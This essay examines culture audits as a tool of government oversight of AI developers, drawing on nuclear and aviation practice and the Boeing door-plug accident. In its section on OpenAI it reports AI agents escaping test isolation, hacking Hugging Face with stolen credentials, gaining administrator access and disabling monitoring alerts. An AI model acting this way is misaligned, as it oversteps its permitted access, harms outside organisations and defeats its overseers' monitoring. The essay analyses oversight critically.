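# Culture audits as a tool of government oversight for AI companies

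## What is a culture audit?

A culture audit is a structured examination of how people in an organisation weigh safety and rules against speed, profit and loyalty. People from outside the unit being examined carry it out, and their findings require a response. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have used versions of it for years. A newer question is whether governments could use it to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. This is difficult to answer partly because different professions use the word "culture" to mean different things.

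A company that handles hazards normally has a safety management system (SMS), the documented set of policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to find and control those hazards. Most oversight examines this system, which is easier to observe than the company's culture. An inspector can ask for the documents and check that staff carry out the steps in them, which is roughly what an SMS audit in aviation does. A culture audit examines how staff use the system and which parts of it they ignore.

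### A rule that nobody uses

Suppose an AI company has a rule that any engineer may stop a model's release if she believes a safety test is incomplete. The rule is in the staff handbook, and the chief executive mentions it at meetings. Nobody has used it in three years.

The rule itself is part of the SMS. Organisational culture is wider and consists of the shared assumptions, values and habits that shape what people in an organisation do, especially when goals conflict. At this company it might include a reluctance to hold up colleagues, in budget meetings as well as release decisions. Safety culture is the part of organisational culture that determines how much weight safety gets against competing goals, including whether a doubtful test still affects the decision once the company has announced a launch date. Bank supervisors and some AI rules instead use the term "risk culture" for how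 an organisation notices, discusses and acts on risk. In the example, that covers whether the engineer's doubt reaches the person who decides, and whether that person wants to hear it.

Safety climate is what employees say, usually in a survey, about how their employer currently treats safety. If most engineers say that their manager would support a halt, that is a climate result, and the rule allowing a halt may still go unused. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016), a research review, treats climate as the surface of culture, because employees can consciously report their perceptions while the assumptions beneath them are mostly implicit. It also notes that many studies of "safety culture" use questionnaires that measure climate. Climate results can also change quickly. The Campbell Institute, part of the US National Safety Council, gives the example of a workplace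 where the climate looks good while operations run smoothly but may look different once work falls behind.

Zohar and Luria (2005) argue that the policies a workplace puts into practice, rather than those it declares, reveal its true priorities. The company has declared a halt rule but never used it. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because the absence of halts could have several causes. Every test may have been complete, or engineers may settle their doubts over lunch a week earlier. They may also have never read the handbook, or may remember what happened to the last person who raised a problem near a launch.

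### Schein's three layers

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied the vocabulary that much of this field still uses. His formal definition, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, treats culture as a pattern of basic assumptions. A group develops them while learning to cope with its problems, and if they work well enough it teaches them to newcomers as the correct way to see things. He separates three layers by how visible they are:

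- **Artefacts** are whatever a visitor can see or hear: offices, documents, meetings, the way people behave. The text of the halt rule is an artefact, and so is the record of its never having stopped a release.
- **Stated values** (Schein's word is "espoused") are the principles and reasons that people give when someone asks. "Safety comes before the launch date" is one.
- **Underlying assumptions** are beliefs so familiar that members no longer notice holding them, such as "launch dates do not move".

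Assumptions begin as opinions. Someone proposes a way of doing things, it works, and people repeat it until nobody remembers that it was ever open to debate. A company that has shipped ten models on schedule without visible harm could come to treat "shipping on schedule is safe" as a fact without anyone having decided that it is.

An auditor can observe artefacts and write down stated values, but she has to infer the assumptions because the people who hold them cannot simply report them. Neither artefacts nor stated values are a safe guide by themselves. *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) uses pyramids to show that similar artefacts can serve different purposes. The Egyptians and the Maya both built them, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were temples as well. The book's example for stated values is Hewlett-Packard, which professed teamwork and consensus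 while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Schein's remedy is for an outsider and an insider to work together on whatever puzzles the outsider. He also recommends interviews about what older colleagues teach new recruits and a reconstruction of how the organisation handled past crises. For the halt rule, auditors would ask the newest engineers what their teammates told them about it, and go back over the last release that somebody had doubts about. They would also need to ask in more than one part of the company, because Schein holds that any stable group inside it can have its own culture, and that these cultures can conflict so badly that no single corporate culture exists. A research team and a product team may treat the same rule quite differently, which a company-wide average would hide.

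This approach has two weaknesses, and both matter more for a government than for a consultant. One is that the auditor can find an explanation for almost any observation. If behaviour matches the stated value, she can conclude that the value is real, and if it does not, she can conclude that a hidden assumption is at work. The best protection is to test a prediction that follows from her explanation. For example, if the real assumption is that launch dates do not move, then the company should also shorten or skip security reviews and legal checks that would delay a launch. If it delays the launch instead, the auditor has probably guessed wrong.

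The other weakness of Schein's method is that it needs an insider who wants to disclose his own assumptions. An engineer has reasons to be careful with a government inspector that he would not have with a researcher.

### Chernobyl and the nuclear definitions

After the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the phrase "safety culture" in its report on that year's review meeting. The panel did not define the phrase until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which describes it roughly as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give nuclear safety issues the attention they deserve as an overriding priority.

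The panel expected everyone in the industry to respond, "But this is what we do already". It therefore argued that attitudes are intangible but have visible effects, and that assessors need ways to use those effects to test the attitudes behind them. This is the same problem Schein identified, though the panel came to it from engineering. The panel also warned that good procedures are not enough if people apply them mechanically, and it offered its own long list of questions to aid self-examination, not as a yes-or-no checklist.

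Two national regulators have since written definitions of safety culture. *Safety Culture*, a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) whose current issue dates from February 2025, describes underlying assumptions that support the value people at every level place on safety. That value interacts with the organisation's structures and management systems to produce behavioural norms that consistently put safety ahead of competing goals. The *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) more briefly defines safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals jointly commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals, to protect people and the environment. The NRC still used the same wording in an inspection procedure of April 2025.

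Under both definitions, the test of a culture is what happens when safety competes with something else. ONR starts from assumptions, which it concedes are the hardest part to uncover, and treats the management system as separate from culture, though each affects the other. The NRC starts from values and behaviours, but in its 2011 statement, which does not bind licensees, it promised that it "will not monitor or trend values" and left that to the companies. Under the 2025 procedure, however, NRC assessors at a plant with performance failures do draw out employees' values in interviews. The promise seems to rule out routine surveillance of values but allow the NRC to ask about them once something has gone wrong.

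Both regulators define safety culture as a good state. On a strict reading of ONR's wording, an organisation that regularly puts its schedule ahead of safety has no safety culture. An auditor needs a neutral definition, under which every organisation gives safety some weight and the audit may find that the weight is small.

### Four activities under one name

People use "culture audit", "culture assessment" and "culture survey" almost interchangeably, for activities that differ a good deal in what they can lead to.

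| Activity | Who commissions it | Who sees the result | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Usually management, sometimes a regulator or researchers | Management, and staff if management shares it | Whatever management chooses |
| Self-assessment | Management or the board | Management and the board; a regulator if it has the power to ask | An internal improvement plan |
| Independent assessment | The company, sometimes because a regulator wants it | Whoever commissioned it, and a regulator with a right of access | Recommendations, which bind the company only if a regulator or the terms of the commission make it respond |
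| Regulator's own inspection | The regulator | The regulator and the company; the public if the regulator publishes | Formal findings and closer supervision, with penalties where the company has broken a rule |

Surveys reach the most people for the least money. ONR, Great Britain's nuclear regulator, commissioned research to develop a survey called the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory, and all of Great Britain's nuclear licensees took part. ONR used it to derive 15 attributes of safety culture in six groups, including how senior leaders behave, whether people challenge unsafe practice and whether they feel safe reporting it. But a questionnaire measures climate rather than culture, and nobody has to act on the answers.

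A self-assessment can go deeper because the company can draw on its own records and meetings, but management sets the scope and can shelve the report. A regulator may still see it later. When NRC assessors prepare to examine a plant's culture, they request reports of this kind from the previous five years.

An assessment's independence depends less on whether outsiders conduct it than on who chooses the questions and who receives the answers. If the chief executive sets a consultant's scope and is the only person she reports to, her work is still a self-assessment. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the results of a nuclear licensee's third-party assessment and uses them to decide which groups of staff need a closer look.

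In the NRC's own assessments, at least two people working separately must examine each trait of safety culture, using at least two methods. This is called triangulation, which means checking a finding against several independent kinds of evidence, such as interviews, documents and observation. The NRC, not the company, randomly selects the focus-group participants. If the evidence consistently shows serious weakness, inspectors record it as a contributor to the plant's poor performance. They disregard low morale or dislike of a particular manager's style unless it contributes to a weakness in safety.

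Under the definition at the start of this section, a regulator's inspection is a culture audit, and an independent assessment is one if someone is obliged to respond to it. A survey is evidence an auditor might read.

### How far the comparison with accounting goes

The word "audit" carries authority because people associate it with the yearly audit of a company's accounts. A financial auditor follows published auditing standards, compares the accounts with published accounting rules and signs an opinion, in largely standard wording, on whether they present the company's position fairly. The opinion can include reservations, but readers treat it more or less as a pass or a fail, and two competent firms auditing the same accounts should agree.

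Much of the practice of financial auditing also applies to culture audits. The auditor should be independent of the people she examines, choose her own samples, read original records instead of management's summary of them, and keep the evidence for each finding so that someone else can check it. Culture auditors also have a rough equivalent of ledgers. The NRC's list of documents to request includes minutes of senior management meetings, redacted performance reviews and the basis for managers' bonuses, which show what the company pays attention to and rewards.

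Culture audits have no agreed benchmark. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, states that no universal definition or model exists. Griffin and Curcuruto report that earlier reviews had found more than fifty different variables in safety climate questionnaires, and that researchers have not settled on a preferred way to measure even safety climate, which is easier to assess than culture. The NRC instead compares its results with one another, calling an insight valid when several methods agree and reliable when several assessors do. This guards against one inspector's prejudices, but it cannot establish predictive validity, which is how well a measurement forecasts later outcomes. That requires comparing the findings with what happened afterwards.

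A culture auditor who announces that a company has passed is claiming more than her method can support. Her method better supports narrower findings, such as that a team approved four of its last six releases before the safety tests had finished, and that the engineers she interviewed did not think it worth objecting. The company can respond to such findings by disputing the facts or changing the practice.

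### What rules leave uncovered

Governments mostly control dangerous industries by writing rules, and rules are written for cases that somebody foresaw. In 1986 Soviet experts led the IAEA's advisory group to believe that the Chernobyl operators had violated a ban on running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of thermal power. The group corrected this in a second report in 1992. No such ban had existed, though there should have been one. The staff had planned a test at 700 megawatts and could not get the reactor back up to that level. Instead of stopping to think, they changed the test on the spot and began it at 200 megawatts. They broke other rules that night, but some later commentators could argue that nothing in the normal operating procedures forbade this step. Whether the test went ahead depended on what the people in the control room regarded as a reason to stop.

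The panel also blamed the designers and regulators. It found that they had the same deficiency as the operators and had not thoroughly analyzed warnings from reactors at Leningrad in 1975 and Ignalina in 1983.

The importance of culture can be overstated. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, states that almost any safety programme will work in a positive culture and probably none will in a negative one. Chernobyl does not support this, because the panel's list of causes also includes faulty control rods and poorly founded procedures, which better attitudes in the control room would not have fixed. Culture matters most in cases the rules don't cover. Such cases are presumably more common for frontier AI developers than for reactor operators, because the people writing the rules have had much less time to learn what can go wrong.

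## What can outsiders learn about the culture of AI companies today?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that was meant to be isolated, then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the breach "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and rapid development above safety and accountability, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

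Bonta claims that OpenAI prioritized speed over safety when the two conflicted. Culture audits are meant to test claims like this, which outsiders can check only against scattered evidence.

### What California alleges

Bonta makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing and allowed agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. He wants injunctions, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation proven at trial. No court had ruled on these claims when he filed the case on 16 November.

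Several of the allegations are about events, and a court could check them against records:

- About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days.
- OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
- OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.
- Agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
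- Agents deployed inside OpenAI suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, which OpenAI had itself reported in early October.

The remark about culture is different because it offers a cause for these events. To support it, the state would need evidence that people at OpenAI saw the danger and that someone with authority went ahead anyway. Bonta came closer to alleging this in a later newsletter, writing that the company "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Proof of who raised those flags and who read them would be evidence about culture. So would proof of an allegation reported in Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026), which states that the complaint accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. But Pravda.ru is a weak source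 for a California court filing, and neither the Associated Press nor International Business Times UK mentions the accusation, so it should carry little weight until someone confirms it.

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company could report a high number because its containment is poor, it runs a very large number of tests, or its staff are unusually good at noticing and recording failures, so a company with a worse culture might have reported only six. Nobody can use the figure to rank OpenAI against its competitors without knowing how many tests each company runs and roughly how hard it looks for failures.

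OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. His claim about other labs has some support. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If companies with different reputations for caution had similar failures, the cause may be a technical problem that nobody has solved. Or the whole industry may be testing dangerous models too quickly, in which case Pusateri's defence would extend the accusation to his competitors.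 Outsiders can't tell from the incidents alone which explanation is right.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had examined OpenAI's records of the breach.

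CNBC (2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissal to outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

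OpenAI rejects this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders say an investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They say the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not say what the three had done. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

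Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break an information rule while trying to help an investigation, and a company can enforce a sensible rule mainly against employees who annoy its managers. Someone trying to settle the matter would want to see the policy, the investigation file, and above all what happened to other employees who broke the same rule, but all of that information is inside OpenAI.

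The effect on the people who stayed is a separate and arguably more important question for culture. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". Balesni said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. Yet the fear could be real even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell how to avoid doing the same. An auditor could ask the remaining safety researchers whether they had changed how they deal with METR since October. A journalist can ask too, but will hear mainly from those willing to take the risk of answering.

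### Employees who leave

The complaint that OpenAI neglects safety predates the breach. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of its Superalignment team and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team was struggling for computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts him among eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left.

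Leike's claim about computing power is more useful than his general complaint, because someone with access to the company's records could compare what the company promised the team with what the team received each month. A large gap would show that the company's priorities in practice differed from those it declared. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they have only Leike's word and the promise.

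Departures continued in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former head of mission alignment among those who had left by mid-August. As the title suggests, OpenAI was also losing senior people outside safety. Outsiders would need to know whether safety staff leave faster than other staff, and why, before treating the departures as a sign of poor safety culture.

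The silence of former employees also tells outsiders very little about what they think, because criticising a company can mean giving up money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said that he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company in future. An internal inquiry might have heard from those who stayed silent, depending on its design. The Washington Post reported that the 2024 investigation into the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave employees no way to share information confidentially, according to Transformer.

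### What embedded assessors may see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models that a company provided, on the company's terms. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. The Hugging Face investigation had more access inside the company, but its three investigators had six days on site in total and gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

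In September Anthropic promised to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a company. Altman then promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of resources, which includes model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor gets only some of these. Their terms differ a good deal, and the blogger thezvi sets them out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

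| Assessor | Task | Models and data | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (at OpenAI) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Employees whom OpenAI approves; Apollo may suggest names |
| METR (at OpenAI) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sampled checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records for that run | Apparently no interviews |
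| Transluce (at OpenAI) | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire (at OpenAI) | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internals of models | Apparently no interviews; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty (at Anthropic) | Safeguards, and whether models act in line with human values | Access comparable to an employee's | May speak with staff |

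The two entries of "apparently no interviews" are based on an interpretation by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee without approval approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

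These limits may be tolerable for the question Apollo is studying, whether a model tries to undermine its overseers, because the evidence lies mostly in training records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a serious effort, with six people working at OpenAI for four months and a right to explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI can refuse information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company agreed not to hide data merely because it might be unfavourable.

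A culture audit needs almost the opposite of this access. Internal messages matter a great deal because they show what people said about a doubtful result before they knew anyone would ask. Test results would help mainly because an auditor could compare their dates with those of release approvals, while model checkpoints would be of little use. The choice of interviewees also matters a great deal. The US nuclear regulator draws its focus groups at random, whereas OpenAI approves the employees Apollo may meet. Such approval can distort the result even when a manager acts in good faith, because a manager asked to suggest helpful people will naturally name those who know the system well and get on with him.

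The rule on publishing interviews would also cause trouble for a culture audit. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. The rule is reasonable for a technical statement such as "the monitor was off on Tuesday", which the company can look up, but it works badly for one such as "I didn't think anyone would listen". Culture auditors often most need to report statements of this second kind, and no company can sensibly attest to them on an employee's behalf. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. That is enough time to repair a software flaw but probably not a habit of ignoring bad news, though a company could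 use it to prepare staff for the questions they will face.

OpenAI did not set up the programme to audit culture, and there are good reasons not to give outsiders all of its Slack messages. The messages will contain trade secrets, legal advice and remarks about people's health and families. Employees who knew that an assessor was reading might also have frank conversations by phone instead. An auditor could partly address these problems by asking only for the messages around a few chosen release decisions.

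The work that comes closest to examining culture is a second assessment, of about eight weeks, that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. thezvi points out that none of the four current assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Anthropic promises more access but has chosen a less independent assessor, Accenture. It says embedded evaluators can observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, which would cover much of what a culture auditor wants. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. METR, by contrast, took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face breach, CNBC reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that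 embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic said in its announcement that, in the long term, funding should come from pooled or government sources.

In early December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definitive finding. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has retreated further, because the limits may be the ones Apollo announced in November and the criticism comes partly from Von Arx's group.

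### Ratings built on companies' own words

Public ratings seem to avoid the problem of access, since a rater can compare many companies without entering any of them. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Some of the evidence comes from a survey in which the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model and, if so, from whom. One company named the US and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and referred readers to the safety document for OpenAI's o3 model. Another said it preferred not to name its testers.

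Answers like these can show whether a procedure exists, but not what the company did with the results. A company could truthfully tick "yes" whether it delayed a launch because of an outside test or filed the report without reading it.

Scoring a company's published policies has the same weakness. A rater scoring openness to outside scrutiny in late September 2026 would have had reason to give OpenAI a high mark, because Altman had just promised evaluators employee-like access. Seven weeks later the company published terms with approved lists of staff and no access to Slack. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Open discussion would be similarly hard to score. In its statement on the dismissals, OpenAI describes daily safety debates that are "often spirited and highly critical", which would earn a high mark. The three researchers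 say that colleagues are now afraid to take part in such debates, and a rater cannot tell who is right from reading the statements.

Published statements give outsiders a standard for judging what a company does later. Critics could judge the November terms this way only because Altman had made a fairly specific promise in public. Readers would learn more about a company's culture from a rating based on whether it kept such promises than from one that graded the promises when they were made. Even that rating would miss any decision that never became public.

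### What outsiders can and cannot establish

People outside an AI company can often establish what it promised and what it then did in public. They can also learn about failures that affected another organisation, such as Hugging Face, see which employees left, and read the terms on which the company gave evaluators access. With this evidence they can make a reasonable case for examining the company more closely. I don't think they can say, as Bonta does, that its culture caused a particular accident, because they would need to know what staff believed before the accident, whom staff told and what happened next.

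Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. OpenAI is the best documented of the developers because it had a notorious breach, it published reports on that breach, and its former employees post about their grievances. A company with loyal or frightened staff and no published incidents would leave outsiders almost no evidence about its culture, and might well look healthier than OpenAI.

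California has already learned more than most outsiders. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and by the time the state sued, the company had told it of more than 80 losses of control. If the case continues, the state may obtain messages and testimony that none of the embedded assessors can currently demand. But it would get them after the breach, for a trial about unfair competition and public nuisance, and every employee would know that the answers could be used against the company.

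## How do aviation regulators audit safety management, and what can that miss?

California began looking into OpenAI's culture only after a breach, whereas aviation regulators require many companies to run a safety management system (SMS) and can inspect it before anything has gone wrong. Their inspectors mostly examine the system and pay less attention to the company's culture. Boeing is a good case for seeing what difference that makes, because a panel of outside experts and an accident investigation both examined its SMS within a few years.

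### The four parts of an aviation SMS

The international standard is Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains. It divides an SMS into four parts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes how Boeing ran each of them in NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025):

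- Safety policy: senior managers set safety goals and the means of reaching them. Boeing's executives signed a policy that included a promise of a "just culture", in which the company treats people fairly when they make honest mistakes.
- Safety risk management: staff identify hazards, assess the risks and choose controls. At Boeing, a new procedure or an employee's report could set off an assessment.
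- Safety assurance: the company checks whether its controls work. Boeing tracked production figures and followed up on corrective actions.
- Safety promotion: training and communication make sure that everyone knows their part.

The US version is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces. Part 5 covered only certain airlines until April 2024, when the FAA extended it to aircraft manufacturers, charter and commuter operators and air tour companies, according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations*. Most of the newly covered companies have three years to comply, so Boeing's safety management system (SMS) will become legally required in 2027. The FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* defines a hazard as any condition or object that could foreseeably contribute to an incident or accident. This definition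 is broad enough to include an instruction that mechanics can't follow.

### How an inspector judges a process

An inspector usually begins an audit by asking for the safety policy, the SMS manual, the register of reported hazards, recent risk assessments and training records. On the form in the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *SMS Assessment Tool*, for example, she marks each element "yes" if the documents include it and it suits the organisation's size and complexity, "no" if it is missing, and "question" if it is there but may be unsuitable. She then visits the site to check whether the organisation follows its documents.

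This covers three of the four tests that aviation regulators commonly apply, which are whether a process is present, suitable, operating and effective. The fourth, effectiveness, is whether the process achieves its purpose. *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool v2* (2019), from SM ICG, an international group of aviation regulators, addresses this test and rates an SMS on performance as well as compliance. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority says it uses one tool for a first evaluation, to confirm later that the SMS is fully operating, and for oversight after that.

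Suppose a company's manual requires the safety office to assess every hazard report within 30 days. The process is present because it is in the manual. It is probably unsuitable if the office has three staff and 10,000 employees may send in reports. To find out whether it is operating, the inspector picks 20 reports from the register and looks for a dated assessment of each. To judge whether it is effective, she checks whether the same hazards keep returning after the company has supposedly dealt with them. This last test takes the most judgement and needs several years of records.

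The FAA often responds to findings fairly gently. It treats a finding as "alleged" until the agency and the company settle how to resolve it. If the cause was a flawed procedure or a simple mistake, the FAA can use a "compliance action", which carries no penalty. The company proposes a correction, and the FAA decides whether to accept it. The FAA also forgoes enforcement when it accepts a company's prompt disclosure of its own violation and the company quickly fixes the problem. This leniency makes sense because companies that expected a fine for every disclosure would disclose less, but it makes oversight depend on whether the corrections work.

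### One hazard at Boeing

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards, but they were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers there had opened the plug to allow repairs to nearby rivets, and nobody created the "removal record" that would have led to an inspection after the plug was closed.

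Boeing had known for years that its staff had trouble with removal records. The instruction on when to create one was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases in which it applied. NTSB investigators reconstructed how the company handled the problem, so a reader can follow a real hazard through a safety management system and see what an inspector could have checked at each step.

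| Step | What an inspector can check | What happened at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Whether staff can report a hazard and the company records it | Employees filed 35 reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024 through Speak Up, a confidential reporting portal |
| Risk assessment | Whether the company opened one and finished it | Boeing opened one in June 2023 and had not finished it when the plug blew out |
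| Control | Whether the company made the changes it chose | Boeing substantively revised the instruction 11 times from 2013 to 2023 and sent staff 12 alerts about it from 2020 to 2023 |
| Assurance | Whether the company checked that the changes worked | Internal audits from 2018 to 2024 kept finding unauthorised removals |

An inspector who checked only whether the system was operating would have found plenty of activity, but one who checked whether it was effective should have noticed that 11 revisions had not solved the problem. She might also have asked why the risk assessment started so late, since it had been open for only about three months when the aircraft was in the factory in September 2023.

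In a 2015 settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses, Boeing promised to adopt a safety management system (SMS), which the FAA accepted in December 2020. The FAA adviser who had helped Boeing develop the system told investigators that the FAA accepted it because it contained the necessary processes and procedures, and that the FAA had watched Boeing carry them out. But none of the FAA inspectors whom the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee an SMS, and none had audited Boeing's. An FAA manager said there was no guidance for overseeing a programme that no regulation required.

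In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Boeing's Renton factory, mostly of products and production quality, and recorded 68 alleged violations. They did not specifically mention the instruction on removals in any of them. Yet the instruction had featured in 16 compliance cases since 2018, nine that Boeing disclosed and seven that the FAA found, and FAA inspectors knew of its history. The FAA had much of the evidence but did not treat it as one recurring problem. Its policy of normally destroying investigation records five years after closing a case probably made the pattern harder to spot. The NTSB identified inadequate training, guidance and oversight by Boeing as the probable cause, and the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor.

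The accident suggests that a regulator's acceptance of a company's procedures doesn't prove the company is safe. It is poor evidence that SMS audits fail, because nobody had done one. A government that reads and approves an AI developer's safety framework has done somewhat less than the FAA had done at Boeing by the end of 2020.

### The panel Congress required

A panel of experts had been studying Boeing for ten months when the plug blew out. Congress had required the review in a 2020 law, passed after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The review was in effect a culture audit, because the panel had to judge how far Boeing's safety management fostered a safety culture consistent with ICAO's manual, and how well the company instilled a commitment to safety above all other priorities. The panel published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization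 Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

The "authorizations" in the title allow a manufacturer to do some of the FAA's certification work. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, inspect parts or do related work for the FAA, but Boeing pays and promotes them. The panel wanted to know whether these employees could make decisions Boeing disliked.

The panel had 24 members. Five worked for the FAA, two worked for NASA, and six represented unions. Four managed safety systems or delegated certification work at airlines, and four came from other manufacturers with delegated powers. The remaining three were two independent engineers and a lawyer. Many had inside knowledge of the industry, but not all were detached from this case. One managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing's certification, and another was president of the union district that represents Boeing's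 machinists.

The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees, from assembly workers to a member of Boeing's board. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

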